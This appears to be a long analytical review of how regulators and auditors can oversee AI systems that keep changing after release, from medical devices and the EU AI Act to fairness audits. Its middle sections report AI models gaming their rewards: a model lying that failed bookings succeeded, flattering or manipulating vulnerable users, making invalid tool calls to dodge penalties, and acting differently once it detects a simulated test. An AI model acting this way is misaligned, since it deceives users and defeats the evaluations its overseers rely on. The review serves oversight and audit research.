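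A regulator can limit mistakes by making each test stricter. If the manufacturer of the monitor expected 20 updates, cutting each test's chance of passing a harmful update from 5% to 0.25% would keep the chance of passing any harmful update across all 20 tests below 5%. But each test would then need about 3,000 unstable episodes instead of 1,400 to have an 80% chance of passing an update that is as good as the original. And a manufacturer that updates its product indefinitely cannot divide the 5% by a known number of tests.

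Feng and colleagues therefore treated approval as an unending series of tests. Their two policies start with a limited allowance for error, use some of it on each test and regain some when an update succeeds. One policy, aACP-BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals. The other, aACP-BABR, limits the share of approvals that are bad and the share of bad versions among those used as benchmarks for later tests. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simpler policies without such guarantees. The two new policies controlled it without substantially reducing the approval of good updates.

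These guarantees limit how often bad approvals happen, but not how much harm each one does. A single bad approval could reduce accuracy more than five minor ones. In the 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for a statistical plan and for safeguards when they reuse test data, but it doesn't set a limit on errors over a whole series of updates.

The guarantees also assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same. If a hospital begins treating older patients, the original program's accuracy may fall from 0.90 to 0.80, and a new version with an accuracy of 0.79 would then pass a test that only compares the two. A fixed minimum accuracy would catch this, but it might also block the best available update. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this weakness with an approval policy that itself learns from monitoring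 data. The policy becomes more cautious when performance often drops, and it can withhold the program's predictions altogether. Its guarantee assumes that the data change gradually. An auditor would also have to examine two learning systems, the program and the approval policy.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers far more than medicine. It applies, for example, to a program that scores loan applicants. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" means that the Act covers the scoring program whether or not it keeps learning. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, and most of the duties below follow from that classification.

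Suppose a lender retrains the program every month on records of who repaid. The lender has no such records for the people it rejected, so if the program underrates some group early on and rejects nearly everyone in it, the mistake persists, as it did in the shops that stopped making offer A. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The article does not prescribe a method, but a lender could get the missing records by approving a few applicants at random.

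Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

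The provider of the scoring program could document that it will retrain the model monthly, keep the same inputs and release no version below a stated accuracy. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment. If the provider later wanted to use applicants' social media posts, it would have to check whether this unplanned change affected compliance. If it sold the program to landlords to screen tenants, the intended purpose would change.

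The EU rule is close to the American one, but the two systems differ in who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews a change plan before the device goes on sale. Under the EU AI Act, providers of systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a change can count as "predetermined" when the company itself both wrote the plan and judged it adequate. Article 43(4) also sets no limit on how many changes a provider may plan, whereas the FDA asks for a small number of specific ones. The technical documentation must, however, explain how the provider will ensure that the system continues to comply.

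For some products, including many medical devices, an outside organisation called a notified body carries out the assessment. It examines the technical documentation and can ask for more evidence or more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only where necessary, after trying all other reasonable ways to verify compliance and finding them insufficient.

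An assessor can judge from the documents whether the provider of the scoring program has planned a good test of its minimum accuracy. But the documents could be faultless even if the provider never carried out that test. Someone has to run the version now in use on suitable data, or examine its results, to find out whether it meets the minimum.

Article 72 partly closes this gap. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. But here too the provider measures its own system, and a lender that monitored only repayments would still have no data on the people it had turned away.

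None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delayed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The 2024 text placed medical devices in the second category.

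### Reward Reports

A change plan describes what a company may do next, but it needn't explain why the designers chose a particular objective or whether that choice still makes sense. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a document for this purpose, called a Reward Report. It records a system's objective, the assumptions behind it, who has a stake in the result, how the system works and how its designers evaluate it. Its maintenance section states how often the designers will revise the report and which events should prompt a revision, and logs past changes.

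For the intensive-care monitor, the first version might record that the designers penalised false alarms because staff were ignoring them. If nurses later reported that the monitor had become too quiet, the designers would add the complaint, any change to the penalty and the reason for the change. An auditor who read only the current code would find the new penalty but not the complaint that led to it. The log could also help an auditor work out whether the monitor's behaviour changed because of retraining, a new objective or a different group of patients.

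The proposal's example reports cover systems as different as a chatbot and a film recommender, but they don't show that the format prevents harm. Reward Reports are voluntary and contain no pass marks unless the designers add them. Their accuracy depends on the people who write them, so a reviewer would still have to check the log against the software's release history and test results. In medicine, a company could use the change plan to limit its updates and the Reward Report to explain them.

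### Monitoring generative devices after release

Change plans work best when a manufacturer can describe a change narrowly and measure the result with a few numbers. Both are harder with generative AI, which produces new text or images. A program that summarises a patient's history can leave out an allergy, invent a diagnosis or phrase a correct warning so vaguely that the doctor misses it. The manufacturer cannot list every possible output, and a single sensitivity figure would not cover all these errors.

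Officials said in the 2025 webinar that the guidance on change plans applies to generative devices but contains no recommendations specific to them. In slides on the subject, the FDA said that it could impose special requirements on a new type of generative device, including a plan for monitoring its performance after release.

On August 18, 2026, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative devices and opened a public docket for comments on how to assess risk, what to evaluate before a device goes on sale and how to monitor it afterwards. The agency acknowledged that these devices may bring risks that older medical software does not.

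Monitoring can find problems that no test before release would have revealed, as the Oralytics team learned when growing enrolment overloaded its software. But it is slow to find rare errors. Suppose a serious mistake appears in one summary in 1,000, and an update raises this to two in 1,000. Reviewers would have to check about 9,000 summaries to have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 100 a week, this would take more than 20 months, and a manufacturer that updated the model every month would have replaced the faulty version long before then. Automated checks could cover far more summaries, but someone would have to show that they detected the errors that mattered. If regulators accept less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, they will need to decide how many outputs people must check and how quickly a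 manufacturer must be able to restore an earlier version.

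## Language models that change through user feedback

OpenAI tests new versions of its models before release, but in April 2025 it still released a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. Other companies now replace some models several times a day, and some systems built on language models adapt without any change to the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI updated it by training it on examples of ideal answers and then applying reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

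OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

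Changes that look harmless separately can together make a reward favor flattery over frankness. In a hypothetical example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. Adding user ratings as 15% of the total reward leaves the frank answer ahead, 0.755 to 0.730. A second change of the same size raises their share to 30% and puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.760 to 0.710.

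OpenAI checked the update in several ways:

| Check | Object examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | A snapshot, on stored sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | A snapshot, mostly on requests a malicious user might make | Did not block the release |
| Expert testing | A snapshot, in conversation | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | The implemented system, with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
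| Monitoring after release | The implemented system, with all its users | Problem clear within two days |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. This was the pre-release check closest to real use. But its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and a brief A/B test also measures only short-term reactions.

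OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its deployment tests measured it. Some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good figures than to these testers' concerns and released the update.

None of the checks in the table covered the specification, which here was the combined reward. Before training, a reviewer could have asked how a reward based on user ratings would affect answers that users do not want to hear.

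OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, it reduced much of the harm without retraining by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, offer an optional trial phase for some updates, and announce even subtle changes publicly. It also said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Until then it had used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. Both accounts come from the company whose tests failed, and neither gives a figure for any test, so outsiders cannot check how good the A/B results were or how much more sycophantic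 the model had become.

### Training on simulated ratings

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which they trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. The models are now old and no real people took part, so the experiment matters mainly as an early demonstration that training on user ratings can produce manipulation and deception.

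The tests covered four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. Most of the tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model answered simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also produced these users' ratings, except in one setting, where the researchers used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then trained the model on the positive and negative ratings, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

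In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see this. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

At first every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval in ratings. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

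An average hides this kind of harm. Suppose gameable users make up 2% of the population, and a model gives harmful answers in 90% of conversations with them and in none of the others. The overall rate is 1.8%, and the rate on a benchmark whose prompts never suggest such a user is zero. Williams and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity and found no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users. The scores often did not change even when all the users in training were gameable.

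OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests might therefore miss a model that flatters only certain people. A better test is to send the same request with different information about the user, as the researchers did when they gave the model two cases that differed only in the user's character.

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm, and both partly backfired. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when this data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking.

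The cue in the therapy experiment was unusually clear, but the effect persisted when the background did not describe the user as gullible. The effect also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. A weaker version later appeared in a real product. After updating GPT-4o, OpenAI concluded that user ratings had probably helped make the model too agreeable, but it gave no evidence that the model had singled out vulnerable users.

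### New versions every few hours

OpenAI had released only five major updates of GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a much faster feedback loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one.

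The post illustrates the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

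Cursor's learning method uses suggestions made by the current version of the model to estimate how to improve it. After each update, the existing data come from an older version, so the company has to release the new one to get fresh data. Release is therefore a step in the learning procedure, and if Cursor tested each version for a month before releasing it, it could update the model only once a month.

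The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them, so they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't describe any test that a version must pass before release.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor updates and tests Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters and runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and it can do this about every five hours. In an A/B test of the method, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

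Composer also learned to exploit its reward, a problem known as reward hacking. Cursor used to discard any training example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as one that reads files. A failed task brought a negative reward but a discarded example brought none, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

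The second exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users are trying to get something done and will react when it fails. This is convincing for failures that users notice, but a programmer may not notice a security flaw for months. During that time, a model rewarded for edits that stay in the code would be rewarded for the flaw. Similarly, the simulated customers who mistakenly believed they had a booking gave good ratings.

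Cursor's other training has produced similar behaviour. Cursor reports that artificial programming tasks led to unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead says the model can sometimes work out that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. An auditor who tested the model only in a simulation might not see its normal behaviour.

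### What an audit lasting weeks can establish

If Cursor released a new Composer every five hours, it would replace the model about 100 times during a three-week audit. At Tab's pace, there would be 250 to 340 new versions. A report on the first version would still be useful for investigating an incident that happened while that version was running, if Cursor had kept a copy. But it would be weak evidence about the version in use when the report came out.

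Findings about the reward can last longer than findings about a single version of the model. A reviewer could have worked out, without testing any version, that discarding invalid tool calls made a broken call better than a likely failure. That finding would apply to every version trained under the rule and expire when Cursor changed the reward, as it did after both exploits.

An auditor could also examine the tests that a version must pass before release. Jackson and colleagues don't give the pass marks or say how many versions have failed. The pass marks matter because small losses can add up, as they can with medical devices updated under a plan approved in advance. Suppose 1% of Composer's edits contain a security flaw, and each update raises that rate by 0.05 percentage points. After 100 updates, the rate would be 6%. A test on 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so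 comparing each version with the previous one would almost never reveal the change. Comparing each version with a fixed early version would probably reveal the rise after about 30 updates, or roughly six days.

The auditor's weeks are therefore better spent designing a test than running it once. The company could run the test automatically on every version and store the results. The auditor could later repeat it on a random sample of stored versions. This would require continuing access to the company's systems and test tasks that the model could not easily distinguish from real ones.

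### Learning with frozen parameters

A check on each new version would still miss changes that happen between versions. A language model's output depends on its parameters, also called weights, and on the text it receives. An agent combines a model with tools and instructions so that it can carry out tasks. If an agent saves notes from earlier tasks and adds them to later inputs, its behaviour can change even though its weights stay the same. A snapshot of the agent must therefore include its notes, instructions and tools as well as its weights. Pan and co-authors use the term in-context reward hacking for a model that learns to exploit feedback through its input instead of its weights.

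Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured such changes. In one experiment, an agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it for malicious code, with and without these summaries in its input. In another experiment, a program spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it used a different model to solve coding problems. The last column of the table shows what happened when the researchers added a caution, which told the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to consider safety:

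| What changed | Response to requests for malicious code | Before | After | After, with caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved workflow seemed harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them, but it tended to favor the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. The memory result is striking because the agent had only been repairing software. But the comparison does not separate the effect of what the agent had learned from the effect of adding any long passage about coding to its input. A third condition with unrelated coding text would have helped to distinguish them.

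Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Ten requests give only a rough measurement, but the refund recorded in the logs is a plausible cause of the change. An auditor who tested the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, and that result would have gone out of date without the developer releasing a new version.

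*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also compares models with and without this kind of memory. It describes an agent that saves interactions that earned good feedback and retrieves the ones that resemble a new task. The agent can therefore repeat a well-rated action in a situation where that action does harm.

An auditor measuring how memory affects an agent over time has to separate that effect from changes in the tasks. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, in the period before the company collapsed. An agent with memory committed more and more violations as it processed the emails, but so did one without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

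The researchers froze the agent's memory after different numbers of interactions and gave every frozen copy the same requests. The agent could read its memory but not add to it, so testing did not change the memory. They also ran each request without memory. For the office assistants in the study, they attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something in memory.

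The third condition matters because a model's answers vary by chance. If a model fails 5% of requests at random, with or without memory, using only the first two conditions would wrongly attribute a failure to memory in 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of cases. In one example that met all three conditions, the memory system had merged the severance payments of two employees into a range of £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in none of the emails.

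Violations caused by memory became more common as the memory grew, both in office assistants and in agents that could use a computer's files and commands. Shuffling the order of earlier interactions made little difference, so the memory's content seems to matter more than its order. This is compatible with the sudden change in the customer service agent, which depended on one bad example entering its memory. The researchers saw the largest effects with requests selected for causing violations in a pilot run. They warn that these rates do not estimate how often violations happen in normal use, though randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at a lower level.

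They also built a monitor that inspects what an agent has retrieved before it answers. It caught 97.0% and 98.4% of violations in two tests on new requests. These figures do not measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms and interrupt harmless work.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect individual failures to individual updates. The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The agent first does ordinary tasks and may revise its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then prevent further changes and test it on requests where the new habits could be unsafe. For example, a habit of giving complete answers may help the user but disclose too much to an employer. An otherwise identical agent that has never changed itself takes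 the same tests.

With all three language models tested, changes to instructions, memory and tools each led to safety failures that the unchanged agent avoided. The changed agents also completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. The benchmark exaggerates the difference in safety because the researchers searched for tasks that the unchanged agent handled safely and the changed one did not, revising each task up to five times. Kimi K2.5, one of the three models, also judged all the answers. The benchmark shows that ordinary feedback can lead to such failures and can help developers find them, but it does not show how common they are.

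*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey published in October 2026, concludes that nobody has established how often agents drift into unsafe behaviour without an attacker. To find out, researchers would need a stream of harmless tasks, a fixed set of safety tests, and records of which changes the agent adopted or rejected and what evidence it lacked. They would have to collect the tasks without looking for ones that cause trouble.

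### Testing whether the model has changed

An evaluation of a language model is useful to a customer only if the customer gets the model that the evaluators tested. Many customers reach a model through an API, a service that accepts text and returns the model's answer. The provider may have replaced the model or changed it to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical test for such changes that needs only black-box access.

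The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference, such as a published copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so even two identical models give different answers. The test therefore compares whole collections of answers. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the API sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

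Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", and the reference answers "yes" 90% of the time and the API 60%. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, the average similarity is the probability that two answers match. That probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for two reference answers, 0.52 for two API answers, and 0.58 for one answer from each. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if both answered "yes" equally often.

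Long answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token, a word or part of a word. "We open at nine" and "We close at five" match at two of four positions. To decide whether an observed MMD is too large to be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly draw two samples from the reference alone and see how large the MMD gets when nothing has changed.

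In their simulations they used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers from each source, and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of detecting a real change depended on its type:

| Change to the model | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Less precise weights or a hidden watermark in the text | 77.4% (median) |
| Weights stored with 16 bits instead of 32 | Much lower |
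| Brief further training on 1,000 examples | Over 50% |
| Replacement by a close relative in the Llama family | About 75% in two examples |
| Replacement by a model from another family | 100% |

In the median case, the test would miss a watermark or a loss of precision almost a quarter of the time, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine providers that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter 1% false-alarm rate and accepted either of two standard levels of precision as a match. Eleven services failed, whereas fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. One provider's version of a Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the three researchers had co-founded a company whose services all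 passed.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to three "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test detected differences from the official versions at the 5% level, including in the answers that one service attributed to GPT-5, and a separate fingerprinting method gave broadly similar results. According to the study, passing the test would not guarantee that a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

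The low cost makes the test practical for a model that changes every few hours. An auditor could save the model's answers on the day of an evaluation and compare them with new ones after each release. For Composer, most comparisons might correctly detect a change without showing whether it was harmful, so the result would be most useful as a signal to rerun the safety tests. The test might also detect changes that benchmarks miss. Gao and colleagues found that training a model on code altered its continuations of Wikipedia passages enough for the test to detect. Training on user ratings could have similarly detectable effects, even if the model flattered only 2% of users.

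If the auditor used a new account, the test would not detect an agent that had changed through its notes, because the account would have no notes and the weights would be the same. A provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send them to the original model. A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would prevent this, but it requires the provider's cooperation and a great deal of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

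## Statistical findings that must survive a model update

Comparing a model's answers on two dates can show that the model has changed, but not whether an earlier finding still holds. Several research groups have studied what an auditor can guarantee about a model's fairness after its owner updates it. Most use a simple measure called statistical parity.

### An update that leaves the gap unchanged

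Suppose a lender's program decides on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and approves 60 and 50 of them. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the approval rates:

|P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)| = |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.10.

Meta's variance for housing ads is a related measure.

The lender then updates the program. In each group, the new version refuses ten people the old one approved and approves ten the old one refused. This changes 40 of the 200 decisions, but the gap is still 0.10.

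Some people can be worse off even when the gap stays constant. The ten people newly refused in group B might have repaid their loans, while the ten newly approved might default. Equality of opportunity would detect this, because it compares approval rates only among people who would repay. But the lender can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical parity partly because it doesn't require true outcomes.

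An auditor could require the lender to keep its decisions on the audited cases, or only to keep the gap. The update keeps the gap but would almost certainly change some of the audited decisions. If the auditor had examined 40 applicants at random, about eight decisions would have changed.

### Holding the owner to its audited answers

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a company that passes an audit and then switches to another model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. Asking those questions again would not reveal the switch. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model the company could switch to in this way has a fairness gap within a small distance ε of the auditor's estimate.

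A random sample can measure the gap accurately and still fail this standard. Suppose the auditor examines 20 applicants from each group, finds 12 approvals in group A and 10 in group B, and correctly estimates a gap of 0.10. If the lender can use any model, it can then approve the other 80 applicants in group A and refuse the other 80 in group B. The approval rates become 92% and 10%, a gap of 0.82 in favour of group A. The lender could also do the opposite, with rates of 12% and 90% and a gap of 0.78 in favour of group B. The possible gaps therefore span 1.60.

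Godinot and colleagues prove that for models this flexible, the range is always 2 minus the audited shares of the two groups, here 2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6. The range does not depend on which applicants are audited within each group, so no strategy can narrow it more than random sampling.

An auditor who cares only about the gap getting wider can do somewhat better. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, count the decisions that would widen it if the lender reversed them. In the example, these are the 40 refusals in group A and the 50 approvals in group B, or N = 90. An audit of B cases can protect at most B of these decisions, so the gap can still grow by at least

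(N − B) / s,

where s is the size of the larger group. With 40 perfectly chosen cases, this is (90 − 40)/100 = 0.50. The random audit protected only eight refusals in group A and ten approvals in group B, so the gap could grow by 0.72. To choose perfectly, the auditor would have to know the decisions before asking about them. Such an audit would also leave the lender free to reverse the gap completely, so the range would still be 1.60.

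The auditor can do much better if it knows the lender uses a simple type of model. Suppose the program approves everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. The auditor can find the right one with ten questions, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Only one model is then consistent with the answers, so the lender cannot manipulate the gap.

Under Yan and Zhang's standard, the lender cannot move its cut-off by even one point without changing an audited answer. Ajarra and Basu (2026) object in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that the standard leaves almost no room for a meaningful update. It is less strict than this suggests, because the auditor may stop asking questions once all the remaining cut-offs give nearly the same gap. Still, the more the auditor learns about the model, the less the owner can change.

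Godinot and colleagues tested how much room for manipulation linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of decision-tree model leave when the auditor examines a random 10% of the data. They used three data sets and 500 different settings. On the two larger data sets, with 6,172 and 22,268 people, the linear models and simple neural networks left little room. Room for manipulation increased with a model's flexibility, and on two of the data sets it came close to its maximum of 2. On the smallest data set, with 395 students, even simple models could fit the data closely enough to be hard to audit. The researchers therefore argue that regulators should have more than black-box access.

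### Declaring the next model in advance

Ajarra and Basu require the owner to preserve the audited gap, but let individual decisions change. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants with the current program's decisions, and doesn't need to know what kind of model made them. The owner declares the set of models it might switch to, called the strategic class, such as all random forests (models that combine many decision trees) of a certain size. The prospect class consists of the models in that set whose gap is within ε of the audited gap. If no declared model has exactly the audited gap, the model with the closest gap serves as the benchmark.

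A weak audit finds one model in the prospect class. A strong audit finds all of them, so the auditor's list must include every model with the right gap and no others. Both kinds of audit may fail with a small probability δ. A weak audit protects applicants only if the owner deploys the model that the auditor found, whereas after a strong audit the owner can choose any model on the list.

For a finite class of |F| models, Ajarra and Basu prove that a weak audit needs a number of decisions on the order of

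(18/ε²) · ln(8|F|/δ).

With 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a sample size of about 86,000. The auditor could estimate the current program's gap to within 0.05 from about 750 decisions per group, but needs the larger sample to estimate the gaps of all 1,000 candidates accurately at once.

### Counting the patterns that matter for the gap

Most types of model have infinitely many versions, because their parameters can take any value. Learning theory measures the flexibility of such a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible way. For example, models that approve everyone on one side of a straight line in a plane can label three suitably placed applicants in all 2³ = 8 ways, but they can never do this for four, so the VC dimension of the class is 3.

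Some of these eight patterns produce the same gap. Suppose two of the three applicants belong to group A and one to group B. Approving only the first member of group A produces the same gap as approving only the second, and approving everyone produces the same gap as approving no one. Merging the patterns that share a gap leaves five distinct patterns. The SP dimension, named after statistical parity, is the base-2 logarithm of this number, here about 2.3.

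Formally, Ajarra and Basu take a sample S with members S₀ from one group and S₁ from the other. Each model produces a pair (A₀, A₁), the applicants it approves in each group. The class "SP-shatters" the sample if the number of pairs that count as different is

2^|S| + |S| − 2^|S₀| − 2^|S₁|.

For the three applicants, this count is 8 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 5. The SP dimension of the class is the largest base-2 logarithm of the count over all samples.

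The formula doesn't always match the informal explanation. With two applicants in each group, it gives 12, but only five gaps are possible, even counting those in favour of each group separately. The formula also implies that the saving is small, because at least half of the original patterns remain if the sample contains both groups. The SP dimension is therefore at most one less than the VC dimension.

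Ajarra and Basu's main positive result is that a weak audit is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite. The number of decisions sampled must be at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε², where ε is the tolerance, so auditing flexible models requires very large samples. For an SP dimension of 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.05, the minimum is 400,000 decisions times an unspecified constant.

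Strong audits are harder. Ajarra and Basu prove that such audits are possible for finite classes, but an auditor could never finish checking an infinite class model by model. They suggest drawing models at random to estimate the prospect ratio, the share of the class that has the right gap. The owner can use this ratio to judge how easily it could find an acceptable update. The method doesn't produce a complete list of models with the right gap, and the ratio depends on how the auditor draws the sample.

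Their main negative result is that neither kind of audit is possible for a class with infinite VC dimension. The proof assumes that any pattern of answers for one group can occur with either answer for a member of the other group, which isn't true of every class. An auditor can still measure the current gap, since random sampling works for any model.

The experiments used two standard data sets, one on criminal defendants and one on students. The original program was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, and the candidate replacements were neural networks or random forests. The researchers drew a fixed number of candidates to keep the class finite. In one experiment, only 7.5% of the candidates had the right gap, and the auditor identified them from 200 decisions. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated share of acceptable candidates was wrong by at most 0.005.

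The estimates of the gap itself were less accurate. The text reports errors consistently below the tolerance of 0.005, but the summary of results lists errors of 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the students. An error of 0.023 would be almost a quarter of the lender's gap.

### When the applicants change too

These guarantees assume that the owner declares its possible updates before the audit, and that the sampled people are drawn independently from a population that stays the same. Ajarra and Basu leave interactive settings to future work.

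The second assumption often fails for systems that influence their own data. Suppose the lender approves 80% of applicants with steady jobs and 20% of the others. Two-thirds of the applicants in group A and half of those in group B have steady jobs, so the approval rates are 60% and 50%. After hearing about refusals, many people with steady jobs in group B apply elsewhere, until only a third of the group's remaining applicants have steady jobs. Group B's approval rate then falls to 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 40%, which doubles the gap to 0.20 without any model update. If the lender had switched to a model from the prospect class, the certificate would still hold for the old applicants but might not hold for the new ones.

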